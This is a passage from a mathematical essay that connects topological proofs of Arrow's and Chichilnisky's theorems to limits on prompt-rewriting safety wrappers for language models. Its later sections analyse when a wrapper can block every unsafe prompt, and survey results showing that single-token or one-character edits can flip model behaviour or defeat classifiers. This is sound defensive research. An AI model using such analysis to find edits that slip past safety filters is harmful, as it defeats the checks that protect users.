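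*Condorcet's Paradox as Non-Orientability* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) focuses on the two edges of the band, which represent preference cycles. If cycles are legitimate, as they are in rock-paper-scissors, we can fill in both edges, and the band becomes a sphere, on which every loop can shrink to a point. If both cycles are the same contradiction, we have to glue the edges together with a twist, which gives a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. So the shape depends on how we treat cycles as well as on the six rankings. Filling in the edges also removes the impossibility, because an odd number of voters can decide each pair by majority if society's verdicts may form a cycle.

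### Independence in place of continuity

Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine the strict rankings of a finite group of two or more voters into one strict ranking of three or more alternatives. Such a rule respects unanimity if it ranks x above y whenever all voters do. It is independent if its ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y. Arrow proved that any rule with both properties is a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies the same voter's ranking.

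For three alternatives, the topological proof goes as follows.

1. Build the band of verdicts for the social ranking.
2. Build a second complex for the profiles. Each vertex records how every voter ranks one pair, and several vertices form a simplex if some profile agrees with all of them. With two voters, this complex has 12 vertices and 36 triangles, one for each profile. Baryshnikov calculated its holes and found one independent hole for each voter.
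3. By independence, each vertex of the second complex determines one social verdict, so the rule sends vertices to vertices. If several vertices agree with a common profile, their social verdicts agree with the ranking that the rule assigns to that profile. So the rule sends simplices to simplices. Such a function is called a simplicial map, and it extends to a continuous function on the drawn complexes, which sends the midpoint of a segment to the midpoint of its image, for example.
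4. For each voter i, take the three vertices where i's verdicts are "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", while every other voter follows some ranking. These vertices form a loop around a hole. Let kᵢ be 1 if the social verdicts form the same cycle, −1 if they form the reverse cycle, and 0 if they agree with a ranking. It follows from the structure of the holes that kᵢ does not depend on the other voters' rankings. The numbers kᵢ also add up to the corresponding number for the loop where all voters' verdicts form the cycle together, which is 1 by unanimity.
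5. No kᵢ is −1, because the others may all hold a ≻ b ≻ c, and unanimity then gives "a above b". So kᵢ is 1 for exactly one voter. This voter's verdicts in the cycle prevail whatever rankings the others hold. The reverse loop gives the same result for the opposite verdicts, so this voter is a dictator.

The topological proof of Arrow's theorem constructs a continuous function, but the theorem does not assume one. In Chichilnisky's theorem, anonymity makes the integers corresponding to the voters equal, so they cannot add up to 1. Without anonymity, one voter can account for the whole sum.

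However, independence limits how sharply a rule can react. If a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives, only one pair changes, so the social ranking can change only on that pair. In the halved Kemeny distance, a change of 1 in a voter's ranking therefore moves the social ranking by at most 1. Arrow's theorem concerns actual rankings and doesn't depend on a choice of topology, so critics can escape it only by rejecting one of its axioms. Many reject independence, an axiom that rules out scoring methods such as awarding 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place.

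Other properties can play the same role. Baryshnikov and Root studied rules that choose a single winner from at least three alternatives. If every alternative can win and no voter can gain by misreporting a preference, the rule is a dictatorship. Their proof uses monotonicity, the property that a winner still wins if no voter moves any alternative from below it to above it. Monotonicity and unanimity together imply that the voters' rankings of any two alternatives are always enough to rule out one of them as the winner. The rule therefore sends each vertex of the profile complex to a vertex such as "b does not win". With three alternatives, these vertices form a hollow triangle, because not all three can lose.

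In *A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Okura (2024) replaces rankings with the regions formed when planes through the origin divide a space. Independence still gives a simplicial map, but the conclusion that there must be a dictator holds only if the planes do not split into independent groups. Three unrelated yes-or-no questions fail this condition, since three voters can decide each one by majority without a dictator.

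### Counting triangles

In *Topological and discrete social choice* (1997), Baryshnikov defended the geometry as more intuitive than "dry combinatorial constructions". In *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2022), Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol thought the original proof was too technical to provide that intuition and replaced most of the topology with counting.

They use the index lemma, which applies to a surface divided into triangles whose corners are each coloured 0, 1 or 2. A triangle with all three colours counts as +1 if 0, 1 and 2 run counterclockwise and as −1 if they run clockwise. The sum of these counts equals the number of boundary edges that run from 0 to 1 minus the number that run from 1 to 0, when the boundary is followed with the surface on the left.

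For two voters and three alternatives, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol colour the profile complex so that a triangle has three colours only if the social verdicts form a cycle. Since the rule always returns a ranking, no such triangle exists, so the contributions from the boundary must sum to 0. The boundary consists of four hollow triangles. In two of them, the voters' verdicts form the same cycle, and unanimity makes each contribute +1. In the other two, the voters' verdicts form opposite cycles, so each must contribute −1. This is possible only if one of the two voters is a dictator.

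This case is small enough to check by hand. Unanimity and independence leave a rule only two binary choices for each pair of alternatives, one for each way the voters can disagree, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate rules. All but the two dictatorships produce a cycle for some profile. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol also give short arguments that extend the theorem from this case to any finite number of voters and any number of alternatives. Topology helps explain the result but isn't necessary to prove it.

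They also refute a conjecture that a non-dictatorial rule exists on a restricted set of profiles exactly when its complex is contractible. Suppose the first voter decides between a and b, while c beats each of them unless both voters object. This rule respects unanimity and independence, and it produces a cycle for only two of the 36 profiles. In the first, the voters hold b ≻ a ≻ c and a ≻ c ≻ b, and in the second, a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a. If we exclude both, the rule never produces a cycle. If we instead exclude the first and the profile with b ≻ a ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a, only dictatorships respect unanimity and independence. Yet the complexes of the two sets of 34 profiles have the same shape, so the shape alone does not determine whether Arrow's conditions are compatible.

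### What "equivalent to Brouwer" means

*The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) lists 21 statements as equivalent to Arrow's theorem, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangulations. The list builds on Tanaka's earlier work on Arrow's and Brouwer's theorems.

In ordinary logic, any two theorems are equivalent, because "A if and only if B" is true whenever A and B both are. Arrow's theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4 in this sense. A claim of equivalence is more informative if one can derive each theorem from the other using axioms too weak to prove either alone. Miku specifies no such axioms and proves Arrow's theorem directly before deriving it from Sperner's lemma. That derivation uses a colouring game in which a completely coloured triangle represents a dictator, but Miku doesn't explain how to turn an arbitrary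 aggregation rule into a colouring.

A looser meaning is that the same idea proves both theorems. The index lemma supports this reading, since it generalises Sperner's lemma and also yields Arrow's theorem. But a shared proof idea does not make Arrow's theorem a statement about continuous spaces. Anyone who doubts that continuity is a reasonable assumption for voting can still accept the check of the 64 rules.

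### Ties as the missing pieces

Fang built a different complex in September 2026, using weak orders, which allow ties. For three alternatives, the utilities that sum to zero form a plane. The lines where two utilities are equal divide it into six sectors, one for each strict order. The six rays between the sectors represent the orders with one tie, and the centre represents total indifference. A circle around the centre crosses all the sectors and rays. For four alternatives, the 24 strict orders become triangles on a sphere, and the orders with ties become the triangles' 36 sides and 14 corners.

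An order B is a face of an order A if B equals A or results from turning some of A's strict comparisons into ties. For example, (a ~ b) ≻ c is a face of both a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c. Fang calls a rule face-monotonic if, whenever voters replace their orders with faces of those orders, the new social order is a face of the old one. Under such a rule, voters who turn strict comparisons into ties cannot create or reverse a strict social comparison.

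Let P be a set of weak orders that excludes total indifference, and suppose both the voters and the rule must choose from P. The orders in P are the vertices of a complex, in which a set of orders forms a simplex if, of any two, one is a face of the other. Fang proved that if a unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic rule exists for some number of voters greater than one, then every connected component of this complex is contractible.

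To prove this, Fang notes that a face-monotonic rule preserves the face relation and therefore gives a continuous function on the complexes. This function is also unanimous and anonymous, so Weinberger's result for spaces with finitely many pieces applies. When there are at least three alternatives, the weak orders other than total indifference form a sphere, which is not contractible, so no such rule exists for them.

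Restricting the orders can remove the hole. Suppose b lies between a and c on a political scale, and no voter ranks b alone at the bottom. This excludes three of the 12 orders and leaves nine in a row. Fang proves that choosing the voters' median position in this row works, with an extra vote for the middle of the row if the number of voters is even. With more than three alternatives, the single-peaked orders still form a contractible complex, but it is unclear whether a suitable rule always exists. The general converse of Fang's theorem is also open.

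Total indifference is a face of every order. If it is included, the whole complex can shrink to that point, so the hole is filled and the impossibility disappears. One rule that then works returns the most detailed order that is a face of every voter's order. For a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c, it returns (a ~ b) ≻ c. The rule keeps only strict comparisons that all voters share, and it may lose some of those. For example, voters with a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a both prefer b to c, but they disagree on the other two pairs, and the ties a ~ b and a ~ c imply b ~ c, so the result is total indifference. A single voter with c ≻ b ≻ a can reduce a thousand votes for a ≻ b ≻ c to total indifference. Chichilnisky's objection that an indifferent society has not solved its problem applies here.

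If we instead exclude all ties, every rule satisfies face-monotonicity, because no strict order is a face of another and the complex consists of isolated points. The rule that picks the alphabetically first ranking then meets all three conditions, just as it met Chichilnisky's. Fang's theorem therefore depends on ties to connect the strict orders.

Fang uses an example to show why face-monotonicity might be desirable. A committee of three ranks proposals by giving 2, 1 and 0 points to each member's first, second and third choices, splitting points between ties and breaking equal totals alphabetically. The top two proposals go to a final vote. If the members report a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, each proposal gets 3 points, and the result is a ≻ b ≻ c. If the first member instead reports (a ~ b) ≻ c, then a, b and c get 2.5, 3.5 and 3 points, and the result is b ≻ c ≻ a. A first member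 who is really indifferent between a and b would therefore gain by pretending to prefer a, because that keeps c, their last choice, out of the final.

But face-monotonicity also excludes majority voting in a simple case. Suppose two voters rank c last and disagree about a and b. The majority result is (a ~ b) ≻ c. If the voter who preferred a becomes indifferent between a and b, the other voter's preference decides, and the result is b ≻ a ≻ c. A new tie in one voter's order creates a strict social comparison, which face-monotonicity forbids. This result seems unobjectionable, so a critic could reasonably reject the axiom.

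Fang's application to housing has a different problem. The theorem requires all agents' preferences to come from a common set P. Fang takes P to be the possible preferences over allocations of one agent who cares only about their own house. But if Ann cares only about Ann's house and Ben only about Ben's, their preferences over allocations come from different sets.

### A forced jump of a quarter of the cycle

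We can avoid the dispute over face-monotonicity by limiting only how far the result moves. Without total indifference, the 12 orders on three alternatives form a cycle:

a ≻ b ≻ c, a ≻ (b ~ c), a ≻ c ≻ b, (a ~ c) ≻ b, c ≻ a ≻ b, c ≻ (a ~ b), c ≻ b ≻ a, (b ~ c) ≻ a, b ≻ c ≻ a, b ≻ (a ~ c), b ≻ a ≻ c, (a ~ b) ≻ c, and back to the start.

The places are numbered from 0 to 11. For every unanimous and anonymous rule F with two voters, there is at least one case where one voter moves by one place and the result shifts by at least 3 places.

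To prove this, suppose instead that every one-place move shifts the result by at most 2 places. Count forward shifts along the cycle as positive and backward shifts as negative.

1. Suppose the first voter moves forward one place and then the second does. If they move in the opposite order, they reach the same profile. The total shifts along the two routes can differ only by a multiple of 12. Each total is between −4 and 4, so they differ by at most 8 and must be equal.
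2. Start with both voters at place 0. Let the first voter go once around the cycle, and then the second. The result returns to its starting place after each tour, so the shifts in each tour add up to a multiple of 12. By anonymity both tours give the same sum, say 12w, where w is a whole number. The total is 24w.
3. Now let the voters alternate, with the first moving one place and the second following. After each pair of moves they agree again, so by unanimity the result has moved from place i to place i + 1. The two shifts therefore add up to 1 or differ from 1 by a multiple of 12. Since their sum is between −4 and 4, it is 1. Twelve pairs of moves give a total of 12.
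4. We can turn the alternating journey into the two separate tours by repeatedly exchanging a move of the second voter with the move of the first that comes right after it. By step 1, no exchange alters the total.

So 24w = 12, which no whole number satisfies. This is the winding-number proof of Chichilnisky's theorem with finite sums in place of continuous motion. It works because the shifts are small enough for us to tell which way around the cycle the result has moved.

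The bound of 3 is exact, because the following rule attains it. This rule divides the cycle into four quarters of three places each, numbered 0 to 3. If both voters choose the same order, the rule returns it. Otherwise, it returns the first place of one quarter: the voters' own quarter if they share one, the even-numbered quarter if theirs are neighbours, and quarter 1 if theirs are opposite. The rule is unanimous and anonymous. When one voter moves to a neighbouring quarter, the chosen quarter changes by at most one, so the result shifts by at most 3 places. The result also shifts by at most 3 places when a move makes equal orders unequal, or unequal orders equal.

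With small changes, the same calculation proves parts of the earlier theorems. The six strict rankings of three alternatives also form a cycle, in which each step swaps two adjacent alternatives. When one voter's ranking moves one step, an independent rule moves the result by at most one step, which is less than a quarter of the cycle's length. So no rule for two voters and three alternatives can be unanimous, anonymous and independent.

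Fang's theorem for all 12 orders follows for any number m of voters. Under face-monotonicity, the result shifts by at most one place each time a voter moves to a neighbouring order. When the voters move one after another from an order to its neighbour, the result is always one of those two orders. If they tour all 12 orders together in this way, the shifts in the result therefore total 12. If the m voters make their tours separately, the shifts total 12mw. The two totals must be equal, so mw = 1, which is impossible for m greater than 1 because w is an integer.

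### Finer cycles and larger electorates

The proof for two voters works on a cycle of any length n if every one-place move shifts the result by fewer than n/4 places. Some one-place move must therefore shift the result by at least a quarter of the cycle, however fine the cycle is. If the two neighbours who are moving a bus stop choose among 360 directions one degree apart, some one-degree change by one neighbour turns the result by at least 90°. If the directions are a tenth of a degree apart, some change of a tenth of a degree does the same.

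If two voters each choose a place in a row, the rounded average of their positions moves by at most one place when either voter moves by one. With more places in the row, this jump becomes a negligible fraction of the row's length. Unlike a row, a cycle has a hole, and adding more places does not remove it.

The forced jump of 3 places does not apply to individual moves when there are 11 or more voters. Consider a rule that averages the voters' place numbers on the cycle of 12 orders and rounds to the nearest whole number. This rule is unanimous and anonymous. With m voters, one voter's move changes the average by at most 11/m, which happens when the voter moves between places 11 and 0. With 11 or more voters, that is at most 1, so the result never shifts by more than one place.

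The result also applies to groups. Suppose an even number of voters splits into two equal camps, and everyone in a camp votes the same way. The rule then works as a two-voter rule that is still unanimous and anonymous, so there is a case where one whole camp moves one place and the result shifts by at least a quarter of the cycle. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, 500 might each turn their preferred direction by one degree, and the bus stop would move in a direction at least 90° away from the earlier one.

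## What the wrapper theorem becomes on neighbouring token strings

A cycle of preferences forces a large jump however finely we divide the cycle. To find out whether the same is true of prompts, we have to define a small step between two prompts and set a limit on how much a wrapper's output may change in one step.

For token strings, the smallest step is inserting, deleting or replacing one token. The neighbour graph joins any two strings that differ by one such edit, and the length of the shortest path between two strings is their edit distance (or Levenshtein distance). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses edit distance for text because the usual Lipschitz constants apply to vectors of real numbers. If all strings have the same length and replacement is the only edit, the shortest path gives the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two strings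 differ. The two distances can differ widely, since moving the first token of a long string to the end takes two edits but can change every position.

On such a graph, the Lipschitz constant K of a wrapper is the largest distance between its outputs for two neighbouring prompts. Prompts that are r edits apart have outputs at most K·r apart, since each edit along the shortest path moves the output by at most K. Likewise, L is the largest change in the score that one edit can cause.

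### A safe prompt next to an unsafe one

Bhatt and colleagues prove a discrete intermediate value theorem. If a list of numbers starts below τ and ends at or above τ, then some number below τ is immediately followed by one at or above τ. They prove this by taking the first number in the list that reaches τ.

Here, a prompt is unsafe if its score is at least τ. We can turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one through a series of single edits. The scores along the way form such a list, so the path contains a safe prompt s with an unsafe neighbour u. This pair is the finite counterpart of the fixed point z.

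A utility-preserving wrapper D leaves s unchanged, so D(u) is at most K edits from s. Since u is one edit from s, D(u) is at most K + 1 edits from u. Therefore

f(D(u)) ≥ f(u) − L(K+1) ≥ τ − L(K+1).

In the continuous theorem, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to z, so the bound at z is exactly τ. On token strings, a safe prompt is at least one edit away from z, so the term L(K+1) remains in the bound.

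Because of that term, a complete wrapper is possible. Suppose the vocabulary has a single token and a prompt has at most 10 tokens. The neighbour graph is then a path, and we can label each prompt by its length i, from 0 to 10. Let f(i) = i/10 and τ = 0.45. The wrapper D(i) = min(i, 4) leaves prompts 0 to 4 unchanged and turns all others into 4, which scores 0.4. It is complete, and K = 1. The bound only requires D(5) to score at least 0.5 − 0.1·2 = 0.3. Another wrapper with K = 1 reaches exactly this value. It also leaves 0 to 4 unchanged, but sends 5 to 3, 6 to 2, 7 to 1 and everything longer to 0.

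Whatever the values of L and K, the bound doesn't prevent D from bringing an unsafe prompt's score below τ. Since s scores below τ, its neighbour u scores below τ + L, and D may lower that score by as much as L(K+1). More generally, a prompt r edits from the nearest safe one scores below τ + Lr, and D may lower its score by as much as L(K+1)r. The bound does limit the safety margin. If L = 0.001 and K = 3, the output for u scores at least τ − 0.004, but completeness doesn't require a wide margin.

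### A finite obstruction

A real obstruction appears when an unsafe prompt has several safe neighbours. Suppose three bits record which of three household chemicals a prompt asks about combining. Any two are harmless together, but all three produce a toxic gas, so 111 is the only unsafe string. We use the Hamming distance, so the neighbours of 111 are the safe strings 011, 101 and 110.

Let D be utility-preserving with K = 1. It leaves 110, 101 and 011 unchanged, and all three are neighbours of 111, so D(111) must be within one change of each of them. The only such string is 111 itself, because 110 differs from 101 in two positions, 100 differs from 011 in three, 000 differs from 110 in two, and the other candidates are ruled out by symmetry. So D(111) = 111, and D is not complete.

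With K = 2, the wrapper can be complete by turning 111 into 110, which is at most two changes from each of the other neighbours. The forced jump is therefore 2. The argument uses only the list of safe strings, not the score or any topology.

A complete wrapper can be easier to build when more strings are unsafe. If every pair of the chemicals is already harmful, the safe strings are 000, 100, 010 and 001. Sending the other four strings to 000 gives a complete wrapper with K = 1.

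The same obstruction holds for any vocabulary of at least two tokens. Let u be an unsafe string of n ≥ 3 tokens, and suppose every string that differs from u in one position is safe. If D(u) differed from u in p positions, with 1 ≤ p < n, we could change u in a position where the two agree and get a safe neighbour that differs from D(u) in p + 1 ≥ 2 positions. If D(u) differed from u everywhere, every neighbour of u would still differ from D(u) in at least n − 1 ≥ 2 positions. So if K = 1, D must leave u unchanged.

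Let u be an unsafe prompt of n ≥ 1 tokens that has three safe neighbours under the edit distance: one formed by deleting one token from u, one by putting a token b in front of u, and one by putting a different token c in front of u. Then every utility-preserving wrapper with K = 1 leaves u unchanged.

1. D(u) is at most one edit from a string of n − 1 tokens and at most one edit from strings of n + 1 tokens. So D(u) has n tokens.
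2. Since b and c differ, D(u) does not begin with both. Say it does not begin with b.
3. D(u) is one token shorter than the string bu and one edit away from it, so it results from deleting one token of bu. Deleting anything but b would leave a string that begins with b. So the deleted token is b, and D(u) = u.

If each word is one token, "forge this signature" might be such a prompt. Deleting its first word makes it harmless, and so does adding "never" or "don't" at the start. A wrapper with K = 1 would have to pass the original to the model.

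Allowing K = 2 removes the problem whenever no two unsafe prompts are neighbours. Let D replace each unsafe prompt u with one of its safe neighbours and leave safe prompts unchanged. Every neighbour x of u is safe, so D(x) = x, and D(u) is at most two edits from x. More generally, suppose every unsafe prompt is at most r edits from a safe one, and let D pick the nearest safe prompt. D then moves each of two neighbouring prompts by at most r edits, so their outputs are at most 2r + 1 edits apart. If five edits are always enough to make a dangerous prompt harmless, there is a complete wrapper with K ≤ 11, so no theorem that limits only K can prove that a larger jump is necessary.

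### Which safe regions allow K = 1

A complete, utility-preserving wrapper with K = 1 is what graph theorists call a retraction of the neighbour graph into its safe part. For bit strings of length n under the Hamming distance, the neighbour graph is the n-dimensional hypercube. Hans-Jürgen Bandelt proved in 1984 that the retracts of hypercubes are exactly the median graphs (cited in *Weakly modular graphs and nonpositive curvature*, 2014). In a median graph, any three vertices have exactly one median, a vertex that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them.

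In the hypercube, the median of three strings takes the majority value in each position, so the median of 110, 101 and 011 is 111. By Bandelt's theorem, a complete, utility-preserving wrapper with K = 1 exists exactly when the safe strings form a connected graph and the median of any three safe strings is safe.

One half of this is easy to prove. Let m be the median of the safe strings x, y and z. D leaves all three unchanged and never increases a distance, so D(m) is no farther from any of them than m is. Like m, D(m) therefore lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. The median is the only string that does, so D(m) = m, and m must be safe.

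The condition on medians means that two bits must be enough to show that a string is unsafe. Suppose that for every two positions, some safe string agrees with x at both. Given any three positions, we can then find three safe strings, each agreeing with x at a different pair of them. The median of these strings is safe, and it agrees with x at all three positions because two of the three strings do so at each. Repeating this step extends the agreement to four positions and eventually to all of them, so x is safe. A wrapper with K = 1 can therefore handle two chemicals that are dangerous together, but not three that are dangerous only when all three are combined.

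The safe strings may not form a retract even if removing the unsafe ones leaves the distances between safe strings unchanged. *On the Medianwidth of Graphs* (2015) gives the six-cycle as an example. The strings of the three-dimensional cube other than 000 and 111 form a six-cycle with all its distances intact, but it is not a median graph, so it is not a retract of the cube. For vocabularies of more than two tokens, still under the Hamming distance, the retracts are a wider class called quasi-median graphs.

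### Counting the boundary

The discrete intermediate value theorem guarantees at least one safe prompt with an unsafe neighbour. Isoperimetric inequalities give a lower bound on the number of such pairs, because they limit how small the boundary of a set of a given size can be.

Let A be a set of bit strings of length n. *Isoperimetry in product graphs* (Diskin and Samotij, 2024) gives a short proof, through a more general theorem, that at least |A|·(n − log₂|A|) edges lead out of A. For bits, the proof starts with a string X picked at random from A. Its entropy, which measures uncertainty, is log₂|A| bits. When every other position of X is known, the remaining bit carries one bit of uncertainty if flipping it gives another member of A, and none otherwise. The average uncertainty, summed over all n positions, is therefore the average number of neighbours that a member of A has inside A. By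 Han's inequality, this sum is at most the entropy of X. On average, then, a member of A has at most log₂|A| neighbours inside A and at least n − log₂|A| outside.

For example, if one string in 1,024 is unsafe, the average unsafe string has at least 10 safe neighbours, however "unsafe" is defined. The average is exactly 10 when the unsafe strings are those that begin with ten 1s.

The numbers are larger for tokens because each position has more alternatives. Abiad, van de Berg and colleagues (2026), in *The edge-isoperimetric number of graphs and their powers*, study the smallest average number of outside neighbours per string in a set that contains at most half of all strings. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this minimum is 25,000. The set of all strings whose first token belongs to a fixed half of the vocabulary reaches it. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 50 million neighbours at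 Hamming distance 1, so 25,000 is about one in 2,000 of them.

These edges could all meet at a few unsafe strings. To count the unsafe strings that have a safe neighbour (the boundary), we need the vertex version of the inequality, which *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (2018) attributes to Harper. Suppose exactly half of all 1,001-bit strings are safe. The boundary is smallest when the safe strings are those with at most 500 ones. It then consists of the strings with exactly 501 ones, which are 2.5% of all strings. The bound τ − L(K+1) therefore holds for at least 2.5% of all strings instead of a single one, though it is no stronger for any of them.

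If 1% of all strings of 10,000 bits are unsafe, Harper's inequality implies that half of all strings are within about 117 bit changes of an unsafe one, and 99% are within about 233. This is an example of concentration of measure.

From 2018 on, researchers used it to study errors in classifiers. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves a lower bound for every classification problem on uniformly random bit strings. As *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) summarises the result, an adversary who can change a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) covers all distributions that draw each position independently, including random token strings. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that an attacker can also find the right changes in polynomial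 time and raise the error rate from 1% to 99%.

For a wrapper, an error is a prompt whose rewrite is still unsafe. If such prompts make up 1% of all strings, the theorems show that nearly every string is close to one. This result requires some errors to exist, and the theorems don't show that a wrapper must have any.

They also count strings that nobody would write. A thousand independently drawn tokens are gibberish, and sensible prompts are a vanishing share of all strings. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which improves the algorithmic bounds to optimal ones, states that its attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for particular kinds of input, such as images or voice. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of real data and concludes that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might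 be Avoidable* (2023) proves, for bounded spaces of real vectors, that a robust classifier can exist only if the data distribution puts much of its probability on sets of small volume. Human language probably has a similar property. Attackers can type gibberish, but they search for strings that work instead of drawing them at random, so a percentage of all strings is a poor guide to their chances of success.

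### How much does one edit change the response?

The bound τ − L(K+1) is informative only if L is small, which it clearly isn't for some prompts. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, gave programming tasks to three coding models and changed the prompts by one character, three characters or one token. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt, DeepSeek-Coder's program no longer had the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the models always chose the most probable token, and repeated runs on unchanged prompts led to different verdicts in only 2 of 324 cases. If vulnerable code scores 1 and secure code 0, this edit alone makes L = 1. With τ = 0.5 and K = 1, the bound is then −1.5, which is below every possible score.

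The measurements of Bhatt and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. On their grid of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score differed by more than 0.9 between some adjacent cells, so the bound is negative for every K ≥ 1. K alone didn't determine success. The wrapper that could move a prompt five steps and the one that could move it eight had the same measured constant of 8.6, but only the eight-step wrapper left no cell above the threshold.

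Most edits matter much less. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports that small edits and paraphrases usually shift next-token probabilities only modestly. But L is a maximum, so a single edit with a large effect makes L large, even if most edits are harmless. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested was sensitive to changes in the prompt, and that changes to the surface form had the largest effect.

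The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues limits how much changing one token, a tiny fraction of a long prompt, can affect the next token the model produces. This doesn't guarantee a small L, because the score depends on the entire response. Suppose an edit gives each token of the response a 0.2% chance of coming out differently. A response of 500 tokens then has a 63% chance of containing at least one difference, after which the two texts can diverge. The theorem also doesn't cover models that reason in writing at a length that grows with the prompt.

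In other cases the response changes too little. Pasten and colleagues asked models whether 100 Python functions would compile, giving each in a correct version and in a broken one that differed by a single token, such as "for" in place of "=". Llama-3-8B changed its answer between the two versions in 21% of cases, and phi-4 never did. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat their answer in 37 to 71% of cases when "not" is added to a question, for example by naming Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models endorsed an act in 29% of cases when the prompt said people should do it, and in 80% when it said they should not.

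A uniformly small L would make these mistakes permanent. Yoon and colleagues reduced them by training the model to shift its preferences more under negation. A good model should ignore a typo but react strongly to a "not", even though both are single edits.

### Should a good wrapper have a small K?

The same applies to the wrapper. Consider the question "How do I make sure these cleaners do not react?" and the same question without "not". A good wrapper leaves the first unchanged and rewrites the second, perhaps as "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" If each word is one token, the two questions are one edit apart, but the rewrite is 10 edits from the first question, so K is at least 10. With K = 2, the wrapper could still safely put the "not" back, but it could not choose the more helpful rewrite.

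The reason to want a small K is that the filter can make mistakes. If it overlooks the "not" in the first question, a wrapper with a large K gives an innocent user the answer to a different question, while one with K = 2 stays close to what the user wrote. That is a reason to avoid needlessly large jumps, but hardly a reason to insist on K = 1. Continuity on an interval lets a wrapper stretch distances by any finite factor, whereas K = 1 allows no stretching. The finite theorem with K = 1 therefore has a much stronger premise than the continuous one, and for an isolated unsafe prompt a designer can avoid its conclusion by allowing one more edit.

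Designers can build a small Lipschitz constant into the classifier that estimates the score. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under the edit distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant. If one edit changes the winning category's lead by at most 1, a lead of more than 2 survives any two edits. On a collection of news articles, the method could guarantee a correct answer for only 38.80% of them against any single edit and 13.93% against any two.

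*RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes tokens at random from many copies of a text and takes a vote of the classifier's answers. If it deletes each token with probability 0.9, r edits can lower an answer's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. An answer with 99% of the votes keeps its majority through any six edits. The guarantee holds because most copies lack the edited tokens. But a "not" also remains in only one copy in ten, so removing it from the question about cleaners can shift the vote by at most 10 percentage points.

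## When the safe region surrounds an unsafe one

A hole in the safe region is harder for a designer to get around than the threshold argument, which has easy workarounds. On an interval, the wrapper min(x, τ) fails only because a score of exactly τ counts as unsafe, and on token strings a slightly larger K often makes a complete wrapper possible.

Suppose a chatbot shows aerial photographs of a town, but nobody may see the prison at its centre. The town is a square 2 km wide, and a prompt consists of two coordinates, in kilometres east and north of the prison. Let the score be f(x) = 1 − |x|, where |x| is the distance from the prison, and let τ = 0.5. Places more than 500 metres from the prison are then safe, and they surround the unsafe ones. The wrapper can change the coordinates before the chatbot receives them. If the wrapper is continuous and leaves requests on the edge of town unchanged,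 some request will return a photograph of the prison itself, which has the worst possible score of 1. The result is the same if a score of exactly τ counts as safe.

### Brouwer's theorem, retractions and Sperner's lemma

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a disc to itself has a fixed point. The no-retraction theorem states that no continuous map sends the whole disc to its edge while keeping every point of the edge in place. Both theorems also hold for balls of any dimension, and for squares and triangles, which can be continuously deformed into discs.

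The no-retraction theorem and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem imply each other. Suppose r were a retraction of a disc with centre 0 onto its edge. Any fixed point x of −r would lie on the edge, where r(x) = x, so x would equal −x, which is impossible on the edge. So −r would have no fixed point, contrary to Brouwer's theorem. Conversely, suppose a continuous map f from the disc to itself had no fixed point. Sending each x to the point where the ray from f(x) through x leaves the disc would then be a retraction onto the edge. Ivanov (2009) recalls this standard construction in *Sperner's Lemma, the Brouwer Fixed-Point Theorem, and Cohomology*.

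Sperner's lemma is about finitely many labels. Suppose we divide a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 into smaller triangles that meet along whole sides, and label every vertex 1, 2 or 3. The only rule is that no vertex on the side opposite corner i is labelled i. Then the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd, so there is at least one.

We can prove this by counting, for each small triangle in turn, the sides whose ends are labelled 1 and 2. A triangle with all three labels has one such side, a triangle with only the labels 1 and 2 has two, and any other triangle has none. The total is therefore odd exactly when the number of fully labelled triangles is odd. This count includes each inner side twice and each outer side once, so the total is also odd exactly when the number of outer sides labelled 1 and 2 is odd. By the rule, those outer sides occur only between corners 1 and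 2. The label switches between 1 and 2 an odd number of times on the way from one corner to the other, so the number of fully labelled triangles is odd.

The lemma implies a finite version of the no-retraction theorem. Each point of the large triangle can be described by three nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1, where coordinate i is 0 on the side opposite corner i. Suppose r sends every vertex of the subdivision to a point on the boundary of the large triangle and leaves the vertices already on the boundary unchanged. Then there are two neighbouring vertices that r sends to points differing by at least 1/2 in some coordinate.

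1. Label each vertex w with the number of the largest coordinate of r(w), or the lower number if there is a tie. This obeys Sperner's rule, because r leaves a vertex on the side opposite corner i unchanged, and its coordinate i is 0.
2. By the lemma, some small triangle has vertices w₁, w₂ and w₃ with the labels 1, 2 and 3.
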